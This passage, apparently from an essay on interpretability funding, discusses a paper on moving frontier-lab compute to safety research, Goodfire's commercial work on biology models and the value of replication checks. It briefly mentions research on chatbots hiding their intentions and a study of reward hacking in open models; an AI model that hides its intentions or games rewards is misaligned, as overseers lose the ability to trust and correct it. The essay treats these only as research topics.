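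*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether a laboratory should take computing power for extra safety research from customers, from research on more capable models, or from both. It derives a threshold above which only customers should give up computing power and below which capability research should give up some too. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The paper concludes that such a laboratory should take the computing power from capability research, since its customers already face limits on use.

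If such a laboratory moved 1% of its total computing power from that 73% to interpretability, that share would shrink by only about 1.4%, while the interpretability team's computing power could increase enormously. But the paper is about safety research in general, and its conclusion can reverse with plausible changes to its assumptions about how much is lost through delay and how much safety research teaches. It also takes the value of that research as an input, so a laboratory that doubts interpretability could accept the whole argument and give the computing power to another safety team.

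Still, the case that interpretability is underfunded looks strongest for work inside the laboratories. They spend little on it compared with development, outsiders can't do the same work on closed models, and each laboratory has a reason to spend too little because rivals and the public share the benefits. Laboratories could make the claim much easier to test by publishing how many people and how much computing time they assign to interpretability.

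### What Goodfire's customers pay for

More money for interpretability companies does not necessarily lead to more research on whether AI is safe. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose, but its investors still expect a return. It sells a platform for training, debugging and monitoring models, and offers the same tools to scientists.

The Alzheimer's project is the best-known example. Prima Mente's model looks for signs of the disease in cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers found the model relied mainly on fragment length. According to the article, nobody had published data on how useful fragment length was for diagnosis.

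Finding out what a model relies on is only the first step towards a medical test. The model might use fragment length because Alzheimer's changes that length, or because the clinics handled samples from patients and healthy people differently. Researchers can measure fragment lengths in new patients from other clinics to see whether the difference remains. This makes biology a better test of interpretability than much of the work on language models, where nobody can independently check an explanation of the model's reasoning.

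Goodfire's other partners include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. It has worked on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, and Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, says Goodfire's tools helped his team extract new biological concepts from the model. The idea of learning new concepts from a model goes back to a paper McGrath co-wrote on AlphaZero, a chess program, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the network and taught them to a grandmaster.

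This work could be very valuable, and some of the methods will carry over to language models. But a hospital has no particular reason to pay for a study of whether chatbots hide their intentions. An AI lab does, but it may prefer to keep the results to itself. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have decided which of Goodfire's results to publish. So far Goodfire has published a lot of research that helps the public, including its neuron experiments and its study of reward hacking in open models.

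Hardly any customers will pay to repeat someone else's experiment, though checks such as Nanda's on the J-lens and inneratom-ai's on neurons have changed how much weight the original results deserve. Foundations and governments could fund more of these checks, along with a large blind audit. Most of this work could use open models, so it wouldn't have to wait for a laboratory's permission.
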